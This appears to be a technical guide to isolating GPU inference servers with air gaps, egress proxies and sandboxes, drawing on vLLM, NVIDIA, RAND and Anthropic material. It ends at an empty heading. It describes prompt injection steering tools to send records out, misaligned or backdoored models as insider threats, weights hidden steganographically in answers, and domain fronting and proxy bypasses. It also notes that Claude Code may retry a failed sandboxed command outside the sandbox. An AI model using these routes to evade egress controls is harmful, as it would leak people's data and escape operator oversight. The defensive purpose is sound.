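# Air-gapped and egress-controlled placement of GPU inference hosts

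## What an inference host holds and who might take it

An inference host is a server whose graphics processors (GPUs) run a trained AI model to answer requests. Banks, hospitals and governments use such servers to process confidential records. AI companies use them to run models that are expensive to train. A 2024 RAND report on securing models against theft cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. All of these organisations have to decide what the servers may connect to, since a connection used to send answers could also leak the records or the model.

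Egress is traffic that leaves a host or network, and exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of it. The strictest way to prevent exfiltration is an air gap, where no network path connects the system to outside networks. A common alternative lets the host reach a short list of destinations through a monitored intermediary. Choosing between them requires knowing what the host holds, who wants it and how it could get out.

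### The path of one request

Suppose a bank employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a loan file. The request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks who the employee is and enforces usage limits. An application then typically searches the bank's records and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, the text the model reads. The prompt that arrives at the inference host may therefore contain far more confidential material than the employee typed.

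vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how one widely used open-source serving package handles a request on the host. An API server process receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It passes the tokens to an engine core, which schedules requests and manages a cache of intermediate results for each one. The engine core sends the calculation to worker processes, one for each GPU. Each worker loaded its share of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at start-up. The workers run the tokens through the weights and produce a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. As the answer grows, the API server streams it through the gateway to the employee.

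A host with four GPUs needs only six processes to serve requests: one API server, one engine core and four workers. Larger installations spread the work out. NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* describes how, in the company's Dynamo serving system, a frontend prepares the request and a router selects a worker to process the prompt. The text may therefore cross several machines before the first word of an answer appears.

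Many assistants also have tools. Before answering, the model can write a database query or code, which separate software runs, adding the result to the prompt. The code usually runs in a tool sandbox, a restricted environment away from the GPUs.

Encryption protects a request as it travels between machines, but the API server needs unencrypted text to split into tokens, and an ordinary GPU needs unencrypted weights to compute. Confidential computing, which uses processor hardware to shield data from the rest of the machine, reduces this exposure. The experts RAND consulted strongly favoured it, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

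### What there is to take

An inference host holds model weights, the text of prompts and retrieved documents, and credentials such as passwords and access keys. These assets differ greatly in size.

The size of a set of weights is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters at about two bytes each. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) notes the download size of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's Azure blog, deploys a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters at one byte each.

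| Asset | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Weights, 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi K3) | 1.56 terabytes |
| Weights, 405 billion parameters | 810 gigabytes |
| Weights, 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes |
| Prompt of one million tokens | 4 to 5 megabytes |
| One page of plain text | 3 kilobytes |
| Password or access key | tens of bytes |

Developers can store a model's weights at lower precision to save space. Kimi K3, for example, takes up little more than half a byte per parameter. At two bytes each, it would fill 5.6 terabytes. A thief could also reduce the precision of stolen weights before moving them, and would then have to move less data than the owner has on disk.

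Model weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of the computing power, data and research that went into training. According to RAND, anyone who has the weights, the model's basic design and enough hardware can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. There is no reason to steal weights that anyone can download. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on patient files needs to protect the files, but it doesn't need to guard its copy of the model against theft unless it has trained the model further on its own records.

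A thief can use credentials stolen from an inference host to get into other systems. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment*, a guide to running the company's packaged models offline, names two that a host may hold: a key for NVIDIA's model registry and a token for Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. The guide tells operators to download the files with these credentials on a connected machine and leave both unset on the isolated host, so a thief who breaks into that host will not find them there.

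These differences in size determine which defences work. RAND observes that the largest models are so big that copying them is easier to notice or prevent. A limit on outbound traffic that stretched the theft of a terabyte over months would still let an access key out in an instant. To protect documents and credentials, the operator has to control the destination and content of outbound data, or keep these secrets off the host. After a theft, an administrator can cancel a key within minutes but cannot recall a patient file or a set of weights.

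Even for weights, traffic volume is a less reliable sign of theft than it seems. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of an inference provider's data centres each day, so 810 gigabytes of weights equals a few days of normal traffic. The same transfer would be much easier to notice from a bank's internal assistant, which sends out a few megabytes of text an hour.

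Some secrets are so small that limiting the volume of outbound data cannot prevent their theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, some of which fit in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Most of that knowledge is in research systems and people's heads, but an inference host holds a little of it in the code that describes the model's structure.

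### Who might take it

The most direct threat is a compromised host, one whose software an attacker controls. The attacker may have exploited a flaw in the serving software, stolen an administrator's password or planted code in a package that the operator installed. RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, including bribery and armed break-ins. Once in control, the attacker can copy the weights from disk or memory, read every incoming prompt and collect any credentials on the host. Training the model to behave well does not help, because these attacks do not depend on its behavior. The attacker can also alter outgoing answers. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who does this to hide fragments of the weights inside normal-looking replies, a technique called steganography.

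Prompt injection doesn't require control of the host. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for a model to read them. If the model follows them, the attacker can steer whatever tools the operator has connected to it. A model that can search customer records and send email could look up a record and mail it to a stranger. The tools' permissions limit the damage, usually to documents and credentials, because the weights normally sit on a different machine from the sandbox. RAND therefore left prompt injection off its list of routes to the weights, except where a prompt causes the software to run code.

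A model may also act against its operator without any injected instructions, because someone tampered with its weights or training data, or because training gave it aims its developers did not intend. Engineers call a model compromised in all these cases, and also when it follows injected instructions. A fault in the weights is harder to defend against than an injection because it is present in every session, whatever the input. Injected instructions work only while they are in the model's context, and screening incoming documents may catch some of them.

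In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) urged AI companies to treat their models as a new type of insider threat. She expected containment to delay a superintelligent system, but did not expect it to hold one indefinitely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also classes misaligned models as insiders, although this first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

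A model's weights are stored numbers and cannot open a network connection, however hostile the model is. Each pass through them turns tokens into probabilities, and other software processes the result. A compromised model can therefore leak data only through the text of its answers, through tools that act on what it writes, or through flaws in the software around it. Taking its own weights would be harder, because a model cannot ordinarily read them as a file and would need a tool or a software flaw that reached the disk. Rinberg and colleagues leave out of scope the case where a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, and their detection method does not defend against it.

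The software around the model deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, for the successor to Kimi K3, turn on a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the host. That code can open network connections if the host permits it. The sample request on the same page includes the web address of an image, which the serving software has to fetch. An ordinary user's request can therefore make the host contact an outside server, even when the model behaves as intended.

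### Where a host can sit

The least restrictive placement gives the host open internet access. In the public version of the server cluster that damocelj describes, the machines fetch software from public repositories, and administrators manage them through a public address. This is convenient, but an attacker who takes over a machine can send any data from it to anywhere on the internet.

Under allowlisted egress, the operator blocks all connections by default, a policy called default deny, and permits only those to destinations on an allowlist. An egress proxy makes the permitted connections on the host's behalf and enforces the list. Damocelj objects that such a system is only as sound as its firewall rules, since one mistake may allow an unintended connection. This is true of a rule that permits too much, but under default deny a forgotten rule blocks legitimate traffic, which users soon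 report.

Tighter designs limit data to one direction or inspect it before it crosses. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass only one way. If it points inward, it can deliver new models and updates to a host that cannot send anything back. A cross-domain guard inspects data before releasing it between networks of different sensitivity, so some answers can leave the host.

With a full air gap, people carry data in and out by hand, and users work on terminals inside the isolated network. This suits an intelligence agency better than a company that sells answers over the internet. RAND acknowledges that commercial models generally have to be available online, which limits how far their owners can isolate them. An organisation can, however, use different placements for different work. Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, suggests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* air-gapped access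 for the most flexible kinds of work on highly sensitive material, alongside vetted interfaces and limits on data rates.

Product names are a poor guide to where a system falls in this range. In the usual technical definition of an air gap, two systems have no physical connection and people transfer any data manually. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a mailing list on network security, quotes a proposal to rule out wireless connections as well. Vendors are looser:

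- NVIDIA's guide uses the term for running without an internet connection, and allows model files to arrive through scp or rsync, two programs that copy files over a network.
- DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM air-gap deployment guide* applies it to clusters without direct internet connectivity.
- AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* is a cloud backup store that customers can share with other accounts.
- Damocelj's "air-gapped" cluster has no outbound internet access, but users reach it through a VPN (an encrypted link across another network), and it shares a folder with a machine that downloads files from the internet.

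Systems that are called air-gapped but keep some network paths may still be well defended. IBM's *What is an air gap?* accepts "logical" and "cloud" air gaps as types of air gap, but rates them less secure than physical separation. Official usage also varies. NIST's glossary entry for *logical perimeter* uses "air gap" for the point where a person reviews a system's output. A buyer learns more by asking which network paths remain, and in which directions data can move along them, than by relying on the label. In damocelj's design, for example, an attacker who controlled both the cluster and the downloading machine could pass data out through the shared folder.

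### RAND's security levels

For weights, discussions of how much protection is enough usually refer to the five security levels that RAND set out in 2024. Each level names the attackers that a system should be able to thwart:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professionals making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target.
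- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups.
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

RAND said that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and it considered SL5 unachievable at the time. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3.

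Isolation becomes a central requirement only near the top of the scale. RAND's model system for SL4 isolates the storage of weights and uses hardware to limit the output rate. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. That exception covers the hosts that answer customers, and RAND called for more research on how to protect them. The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights. A host could satisfy SL4 while a badly configured tool sent out customer records, so a hospital cannot use these levels to set its requirements for protecting patient files.

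## The connections a GPU inference host needs

Once the software and weights are on its disk, an inference host can answer requests without contacting anything outside the organisation. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes running a 120-billion-parameter model in a container (a packaged program that runs in its own restricted area of a machine) with no network access. Requests reach the model through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. To check that its packaged models work without outside connections, NVIDIA suggests blocking all outbound traffic, restarting the software and sending a test request.

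Most outbound connections exist for installation, monitoring or convenience. Default settings often leave them open, but the operator can remove them, redirect them to a mirror (a copy of the service inside the network) or send them through a proxy.

### Connections to the outside

| Connection | When it happens | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Installation, sometimes every start | Mirror, then switch off downloads |
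| Container images, drivers and packages | Installation and updates | Mirror |
| Licence checks | Depends on the product | Remove, or run a licence server inside |
| Usage telemetry | Every 10 minutes in vLLM | Remove |
| Logs and metrics | Continuously | Keep inside, or proxy from a separate collector |
| Time | Continuously | Mirror |
| Name lookup | Whenever software uses a machine's name | Mirror, for internal names only |
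| Certificate checks | When a connection opens | Mirror |
| Remote attestation | Before a protected host receives its keys | Run the verifier inside, or proxy |
| Images and other media linked in requests | During requests | Remove, or proxy to named sites |
| Tools | During requests | Move to another machine |

Installing even a simple server involves downloads from several outside sources. Senges fetched GPU drivers from NVIDIA, three model files from Hugging Face, and the source code for the serving program, llama.cpp, from GitHub. For production, Senges recommends an internal registry, a local store of approved software.

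The operator has to mirror more than the main program. NVIDIA's installation package for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across machines, can start helper containers, one of which uses a general-purpose public image by default. Downloads can also happen after installation. NVIDIA notes that in an older version of its packaged models, a container without a storage volume for its cache downloads the whole model every time it starts. If the operator blocks outbound traffic after the first start, that host will work until its next restart and then fail. The forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* recommends a setting that makes vLLM load models from the local cache without trying the network.

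Licence checks vary by product. vLLM and llama.cpp are open source and make none. NVIDIA's packaged models start without access keys or an outbound connection, so they do not need to reach a licence server at start-up. Buyers of other commercial software should ask whether it runs offline or whether the vendor supplies a licence server they can install inside their own network.

Telemetry is easier to deal with. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, the software reports anonymous data by default, such as the type of GPU, the model's architecture and various settings. The code in vLLM's *usage_lib* sends an update every 10 minutes, and setting one environment variable turns this off. Defaults differ between products. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for one of its packaged biology models list telemetry as off by default. vLLM's reports contain no prompts, but the host gains nothing from sending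 the reports, and each entry on an allowlist is another destination the operator has to trust.

Logs need more care because they may contain the data the operator wants to protect. In a laboratory build by Cisco (2026), two clusters with 16 GPUs in total send prompts, responses and records of network activity to Splunk, a log-analysis system. The log collector can reach only a fixed list of cloud addresses. Cisco intends prompts and responses to stay on the premises, but it has not yet captured the outbound traffic to confirm that they do. It is safest for inference hosts to send logs only to an internal collector, which removes sensitive text before forwarding anything.

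Hosts need accurate time to check certificates and order log entries. They also need name lookup (DNS), which turns a machine's name into a network address. Both services can run inside the cluster. *Network Security*, a page in the manual for the cluster-installation toolkit Omnia, lists them on a management machine there. The internal name server should answer only for internal names, because queries forwarded to the internet can carry data out.

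A program checks a certificate to confirm the identity of the machine it is contacting, and may query the issuer to find out whether the certificate is still valid. A host that contacts only internal machines rarely needs an outside connection for these checks, because it can rely on the organisation's own certificate authority, which can publish its list of cancelled certificates inside the network.

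The host also fetches any images that users link to in their requests. vLLM's security guide warns that such a link may point to an internal service, such as the cloud metadata service, which often supplies machines with access keys. The operator can restrict these fetches to named sites and stop vLLM from following redirects to others. A simpler option is to require users to send the image itself, so that the host does not have to fetch it.

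### Traffic inside the cluster

An egress proxy handles only traffic that leaves the network. In a large inference system, some of the most sensitive traffic never does.

vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* describes a model spread across two machines with eight GPUs each. The GPUs exchange intermediate results as they generate each token. For speed, the vLLM developers recommend InfiniBand, a type of high-speed network, with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. A firewall running on the host's CPU does not see this traffic. The operator has to restrict it in the network itself, either by giving the GPUs their own switches with no link to other networks or by dividing the InfiniBand network into partitions that only listed machines can join.

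The serving processes also exchange messages over ordinary network connections, which vLLM's security guide describes as insecure by default. The messages are unencrypted, and PyTorch, the machine-learning library that handles many of them, accepts connections from any machine without checks. An attacker who reaches this network can exploit the message format to run code on the hosts. PyTorch may listen on every network interface even when vLLM uses only one machine, so a single-machine deployment needs a firewall too.

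An intruder on this network could read intermediate results computed from users' prompts. The model's weights may also cross it. Some models contain "experts", blocks of weights that each process only some of the tokens, and vLLM has an optional feature that moves experts between GPUs to balance the load, by default every 3,000 steps.

A model that fits on one machine avoids this exposure. Senges chose a model with about 60 gigabytes of weights and bought a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, for about €9,000, so that a single GPU could hold everything. Cisco's machines have adapters for traffic between GPUs, but the company left them unused.

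vLLM's developers suggest either copying the model to every machine or keeping it on a shared file system. The hosts need only read access to the weights. Write access would let one compromised host alter the model for all the others, or leave stolen data where a connected machine could collect it. Each host should also keep a private vLLM cache, because the software loads the contents of its cache directories without checking for tampering, and some of the file formats can run code.

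Most servers also contain a management controller, a small computer with its own network connection. Administrators use it to switch the server on, update its firmware or reinstall its operating system remotely. It works even when the main operating system is off, so that system's firewall does not restrict it. Someone who controls it could start the server from their own software and read any unencrypted disk. Cisco's build has a separate management network for these controllers. Such a network should accept connections only from administrators' machines and have no route to the internet, or traffic could leave through it and bypass the egress proxy.

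### Flaws in the serving software

The security of an inference host depends heavily on who can reach its serving software. GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) describes a flaw in Ray, a framework that vLLM can use to coordinate work across machines. Anyone with network access to certain Ray control interfaces could submit a job and run code on the cluster. On an inference cluster, that could expose the weights, the prompts in progress and any credentials on the machines.

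Ray 2.52.0 introduced an access token that blocks such requests. Ray's *Token Authentication* lists the feature as off by default, though the developers plan to turn it on by default in a future release. The token is a modest defence because Ray stores it in plain text, it does not expire, and it gives no protection against eavesdropping. In Ray's security guide, the developers say that Ray is designed to run any code it receives, and they tell operators to enforce isolation outside Ray.

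The other flaw, CVE-2025-46570, let one vLLM user learn about another's prompts. To save work, vLLM keeps its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way, so the later answer starts sooner. An attacker could guess how someone else's prompt began, submit the guess and time the response. Research cited in vLLM's security guide found that the delay revealed a match almost perfectly with as few as eight tokens. An air gap does not stop this attack, because the attacker is an authorised user who measures delays in their own answers.

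vLLM now accepts a salt, a secret value attached to each request, and shares stored results only between requests with the same salt. The operator has to add it, because vLLM does not use one by default. The developers caution that salts reduce the risk without fully isolating users, and recommend a separate copy of vLLM for each customer who must be kept apart from the others.

According to its documentation, vLLM's API key protects only some of the server's web addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can use the unprotected addresses to query the model, pause the service or update the weights without the key. The developers recommend placing vLLM behind a reverse proxy that passes on only requests for listed addresses. The gateway can serve as this proxy. These restrictions matter more on an isolated host because it usually receives software fixes later.

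### Keeping tools away from the GPUs

A model with tools can cause connections that an ordinary chat model cannot. vLLM's *Responses API* (2026) describes two kinds of tools. With function tools, the model writes a request and the calling application carries it out. With tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, vLLM contacts the tool's server itself, adds the result to the conversation and continues generating.

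Having the inference host connect to tools itself saves the application some work, but the host then opens connections in response to text the model writes, which prompt injection can influence. With function tools, the host needs no route to any tool, and the application can check each request before acting on it.

Running code on the inference host is riskier still. vLLM's optional demonstration tools include a code interpreter that runs code written by the model in a container that, by default, has no network isolation. If a malicious document causes the model to write a program that probes the local network, the program may be able to reach PyTorch's internal connections, which accept messages without checks, and attack the serving software through them. It may also reach the cloud metadata service and collect access keys.

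If the tool sandbox is on a separate machine with no route to the cluster, a program running in it cannot reach the serving software or the weights. A container is a weaker barrier because it shares its host's kernel. Senges acknowledged that virtual machines would probably isolate the model better, but accepted containers on an isolated network for a service whose first version had no agents or connections to other systems. That choice would be harder to defend if the model could run code.

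Separate machines also make it possible to divide up credentials, so that a break-in at one does not open the rest:

| Machine | What it needs | What to keep off it |
|---|---|---|
| Staging machine, which downloads models | Hugging Face and NVIDIA registry keys | Access to prompts and customer records |
| Gateway | Means of checking users' identities, and a key for vLLM | Database passwords |
| Application server | Database access limited to the current user's rights | Registry keys, access to stored weights |
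| Inference host | Its own certificate, read-only access to stored weights | Registry, cloud and database keys |
| Tool sandbox | Nothing, or a short-lived key for one task | Access to the serving cluster and its storage |

vLLM's defaults can undermine this division. In some installations that use Ray, vLLM copies almost every environment variable from its main process to the workers on other machines. Operators often store access keys in these variables, so a Hugging Face token set on one machine may appear on all of them. They can exclude variables by name, or supply keys through a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and controls who can retrieve them. Loading weights from cloud storage creates a similar problem, because the host then needs a cloud key. Copying the weights to local disk beforehand removes that need.

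### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing addresses a different threat, that of someone who controls the machine running the serving software. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider or a server administrator cannot read it. A GPU with this feature protects its own memory and exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine. Prompts and weights therefore stay hidden from the rest of the server while the GPU processes them.

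The owner of the weights needs some assurance that the protection is active before sending them, and remote attestation provides it. The processor and GPU each produce a signed report of their configuration and loaded firmware or software. A program called a verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with approved values. If they match, a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

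The verifier needs approved values and certificate information from the hardware manufacturers. A connected site can fetch them through a proxy, but an isolated site has to run the verifier inside its own network and import them regularly. If the copy is old, the verifier may still approve firmware that the manufacturer has since found to be unsafe.

The serving software inside a protected virtual machine works with unencrypted prompts and can send them to any address that the network allows. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that software gains the same access. Attestation can confirm that the host started an approved version of vLLM, but an approved version may still contain a flaw or load a compromised model. The operator therefore also needs network rules and should enforce them outside the virtual machine, where an intruder in the serving software cannot change them. vLLM also sends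 messages between machines unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, even when both machines' memory is protected.

### A two-node example

Suppose an organisation uses vLLM to run a model that is too large for one server on two machines, node A and node B, with eight GPUs each. Following vLLM's usual advice, it puts half of the model's layers on each node and splits each layer across that node's eight GPUs. Node A runs the API server. Node B runs in "headless" mode, in which it contributes its GPUs but does not accept users' requests, as NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment* explains for a similar set-up.

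The operator connects the nodes with vLLM's built-in method instead of Ray, which keeps the firewall rules short. By default, Ray uses port 6379 for cluster control, 8265 for its dashboard, 10001 for remote clients, 52365 for an agent on each machine, and 10002 to 19999 for workers. It also picks several other ports at random.

| Source | Destination | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Node A | TCP 8000 | Requests and answers |
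| Node B | Node A | TCP 29501 | Joining the cluster at start-up |
| Nodes A and B | Each other, on a private network | Chosen at run time | Messages between serving processes |
| GPUs in A and B | Each other | InfiniBand, no TCP port | Intermediate results for each token |
| Nodes A and B | Storage server | TCP 2049 | Reading the weights |
| Nodes A and B | Internal registry | TCP 443 | Container images, during updates only |
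| Nodes A and B | Internal time server | UDP 123 | Setting the clock |
| Nodes A and B | Internal name server | UDP and TCP 53 | Looking up internal names |
| Nodes A and B | Log collector | TCP 4317 | Logs and metrics |
| Administrators' access server | Nodes A and B | TCP 22 | Maintenance |
| Administrators' access server | Management controllers | TCP 443, on the management network | Power, firmware and recovery |

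The firewall allows replies to these connections and blocks everything else. vLLM picks some ports only when it starts, so the operator cannot list them all in advance. The firewall therefore allows traffic on any port between the two nodes, but only on a private network that no other machine can join. The operator sets vLLM to use each node's address on that network.

None of the connections in the table go to the internet, so the same rules suit both an air-gapped site and one with allowlisted egress. With allowlisted egress, the staging machine and log collector could reach approved destinations through the egress proxy while the GPU hosts stayed cut off from the internet. A compromised GPU host could still try to send data out through the log collector, so the operator has to limit what the collector accepts and forwards.

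An administrator should test that permitted connections work and that forbidden ones fail. Cisco applied default-deny rules throughout its AI clusters but had not yet tested whether they blocked forbidden traffic, and its main perimeter firewall was installed in the rack but not configured. On the two-node cluster, the administrator could try to reach a public website, a management controller and the tool sandbox from each node. Every attempt should fail, both before and after a restart.

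## How an allowlisting egress proxy works

In the two-node example, only the staging machine and the log collector use the egress proxy. Some organisations put their inference hosts behind one too, for example when a commercial product has to check its licence online.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose the staging machine has to download a model from Hugging Face:

1. The staging machine has no direct route to the internet. A firewall on separate equipment lets it reach the proxy and drops all its other outbound traffic.
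2. The download program reads the proxy's address from a setting, usually an environment variable called HTTPS_PROXY. It asks the proxy for a connection to huggingface.co on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
3. The proxy identifies the machine and checks the hostname and port against that machine's allowlist. If they are not on it, the proxy returns an error and logs the refusal.
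4. If they are, the proxy looks up the network address for that name. It refuses to continue if the address is inside the organisation's own network.
5. The proxy connects to the address. The program and Hugging Face then set up encryption using TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, and the proxy passes the encrypted data between them without reading it.
6. When the connection closes, the proxy logs the time, the machine, the hostname, the address and the number of bytes sent each way.

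Without the address check, whoever controls an allowed name could point it at an internal server and use the proxy to get around the firewall.

Each machine can have its own allowlist. The log collector's list might contain only one server at a log-analysis company, so an attacker who took over the collector could not use the staging machine's route to Hugging Face. Allowlists often need more entries than the operator expects, because many sites redirect large downloads to a storage service with a different hostname. The proxy's log of refused requests shows which hostnames are missing.

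### Why the proxy sits outside the host

Malicious code on the staging machine can ignore the HTTPS_PROXY setting, but the proxy is its only route to the internet. If the firewall ran on the staging machine, an attacker with administrator rights could switch it off and connect directly.

An operator also cannot rely on the model to refuse harmful instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports a test in which about 0.1% of prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a single attempt, and 5 or 6% succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. A firewall rule works the same way however persuasive the text is. After an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the model's environment, such as egress controls, would have stopped the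 attack.

The company applies this principle in Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and would keep working if an attacker took full control inside the virtual machine.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

Anthropic has also documented the network restrictions in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Willison, who praised the May account, complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly.

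Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and executes shell commands that the model writes. With the sandbox on, each command on Linux runs in a separate network namespace, which has no direct connection to the outside network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the only way out as a Unix socket connected to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. On macOS, the operating system blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

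The proxy compares each hostname with an allowlist that starts empty. According to Anthropic's documentation, tools such as curl and npm work once their destination is on the list. Plain ssh and most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host. Non-TCP traffic cannot leave.

Once a name passes the allowlist, the proxy resolves it and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, which include the cloud metadata service's address. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The proxy still permits private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8 because developers often need internal servers. An operator who copies the design for an inference host should block those ranges as well.

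Several defaults favour convenience over containment:

- The sandbox is off until the user turns it on.
- It covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after asking the user.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it.
- When a command tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code can ask the user to approve it.

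Administrators can change all of these. Asking the user is a weak safeguard, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A server has no user present to ask, so its proxy should refuse the connection.

A server should also stay cut off when its proxy fails. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's main catalogue of safeguards, calls this failing secure. An inference host whose only route out runs through the proxy fails secure automatically, because a crashed proxy carries no traffic.

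Claude Code's proxy runs on the same computer as the sandbox, so it can restrict commands inside the sandbox but not an attacker who controls the whole computer. The design of an inference host has to account for that attacker, so the proxy should run on a separate machine, with a private network in place of the namespace.

Operators have reason to be wary of writing their own proxy. Anthropic says that its own allowlist proxy failed, while the established isolation software in its products held up. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records another fault in Anthropic's own code, which did not properly enforce the network restriction when the allowlist was empty.

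### What a proxy can filter

A filter can distinguish destinations by address, or more finely by reading the request. HTTPS encrypts the request, so the proxy must decrypt it to apply finer rules.

| Filter on | Needs decryption | Example of a rule | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | No | Allow one licence server | Data for other sites at the same address |
| Hostname | No | Allow huggingface.co | Uploads to anyone's account on that site |
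| Full web address and method | Yes, for HTTPS | Allow downloads of one model's files | Small secrets hidden in a permitted address |
| Content | Yes, for HTTPS | Allow only log records in a fixed format | Data disguised as a valid record |

Address rules work well for a supplier's server with its own fixed address, but poorly for large websites, which change addresses often and may share them with thousands of other sites. Address rules can also protect internal machines. *Locked-down defences*, a page from an open-source project that isolates Claude Code, describes routing rules that block private address ranges so that a compromised session cannot attack the local network.

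Claude Code's built-in proxy filters by the hostname that the program gives it, and Anthropic warns that malicious code could exploit this through domain fronting. The code asks the proxy to connect to an allowed site on a large content-delivery network, which hosts many websites on shared servers. Inside the encrypted connection, it then requests an unlisted site on the same network. If the network does not check that the two names match, it delivers the data to the unlisted site.

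An attacker may not need this trick. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a rule that lets a machine fetch source code from github.com may also let it upload files to an attacker's repository. Anthropic had this problem with its own service, when an outside report showed that Cowork could be made to send a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The company now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything the destination can do.

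Inference hosts should therefore connect, where possible, to destinations that serve only their own organisation. If the log collector sends to a private server that accepts records only from that organisation, a hostname rule may be enough. Shared services such as GitHub and cloud storage need finer rules.

A proxy can filter web requests by method, which indicates the request's purpose. GET normally fetches data and POST normally sends it, so a proxy could allow GET requests for one model's files and refuse every POST. An attacker could still hide a password in the address of a GET request, so the rule should list exact addresses and reject any request that adds text to them.

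Content rules can also check whose account a request uses. To fix the Cowork problem, Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. Because of this placement, an intruder with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

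The web version of Claude Code uses a stronger arrangement for git. As Anthropic explains, git has only a limited credential inside the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox verifies that credential and checks the request, for example that it changes only the permitted branch. The proxy then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Code in the sandbox cannot leak the token because it never has it. An inference operator could use the same method for any outside service that requires a key.

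### Decrypting traffic to inspect it

To read HTTPS traffic, the proxy has to impersonate the destination. The operator first creates a certificate authority and configures the host to trust it. When the host connects to github.com, the proxy presents its own certificate for that name, signed by this authority. It sets up one encrypted connection with the host and another with GitHub, and can read or change everything that passes between them.

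The proxy now handles prompts, files and passwords in readable form, so an attacker who breaks into it can collect them from every machine it serves. An attacker who steals the authority's signing key and can intercept traffic can also impersonate any website to the machines that trust that authority. Operators can reduce this risk by creating a separate authority for the inference cluster and keeping its signing key in dedicated hardware.

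The host also can no longer check the real site's certificate, because it sees only the proxy's. In its alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells organisations to make sure their inspection products check certificates correctly. A product that does not could connect to an impostor while the host receives a certificate that looks valid.

Decryption can break software as well. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from their contents, so a proxy that alters a request invalidates the signature. Claude Code has an experimental option that gives commands a placeholder credential, which the proxy replaces with the real one in outgoing requests. The proxy also recalculates the signature for Amazon requests, but Anthropic says the proxy cannot do this for some kinds, including streaming uploads.

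This option decrypts traffic without filtering its content. Anthropic directs users who need inspection to supply their own proxy. Claude Code's allowlist and address check don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so it has to enforce its own rules. Users can instead have the built-in proxy forward traffic to a company proxy. The allowlist still applies, but the company proxy looks up the hostnames, so it has to check the addresses itself.

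An inference cluster with few destinations can limit these risks by decrypting only the connections that need it. The operator gains little from decrypting traffic to a server it controls, because it can inspect the data there. Decryption is more useful for shared services, where the contents of a request may be the only sign that data is going to the wrong account.

### Controlling name lookup

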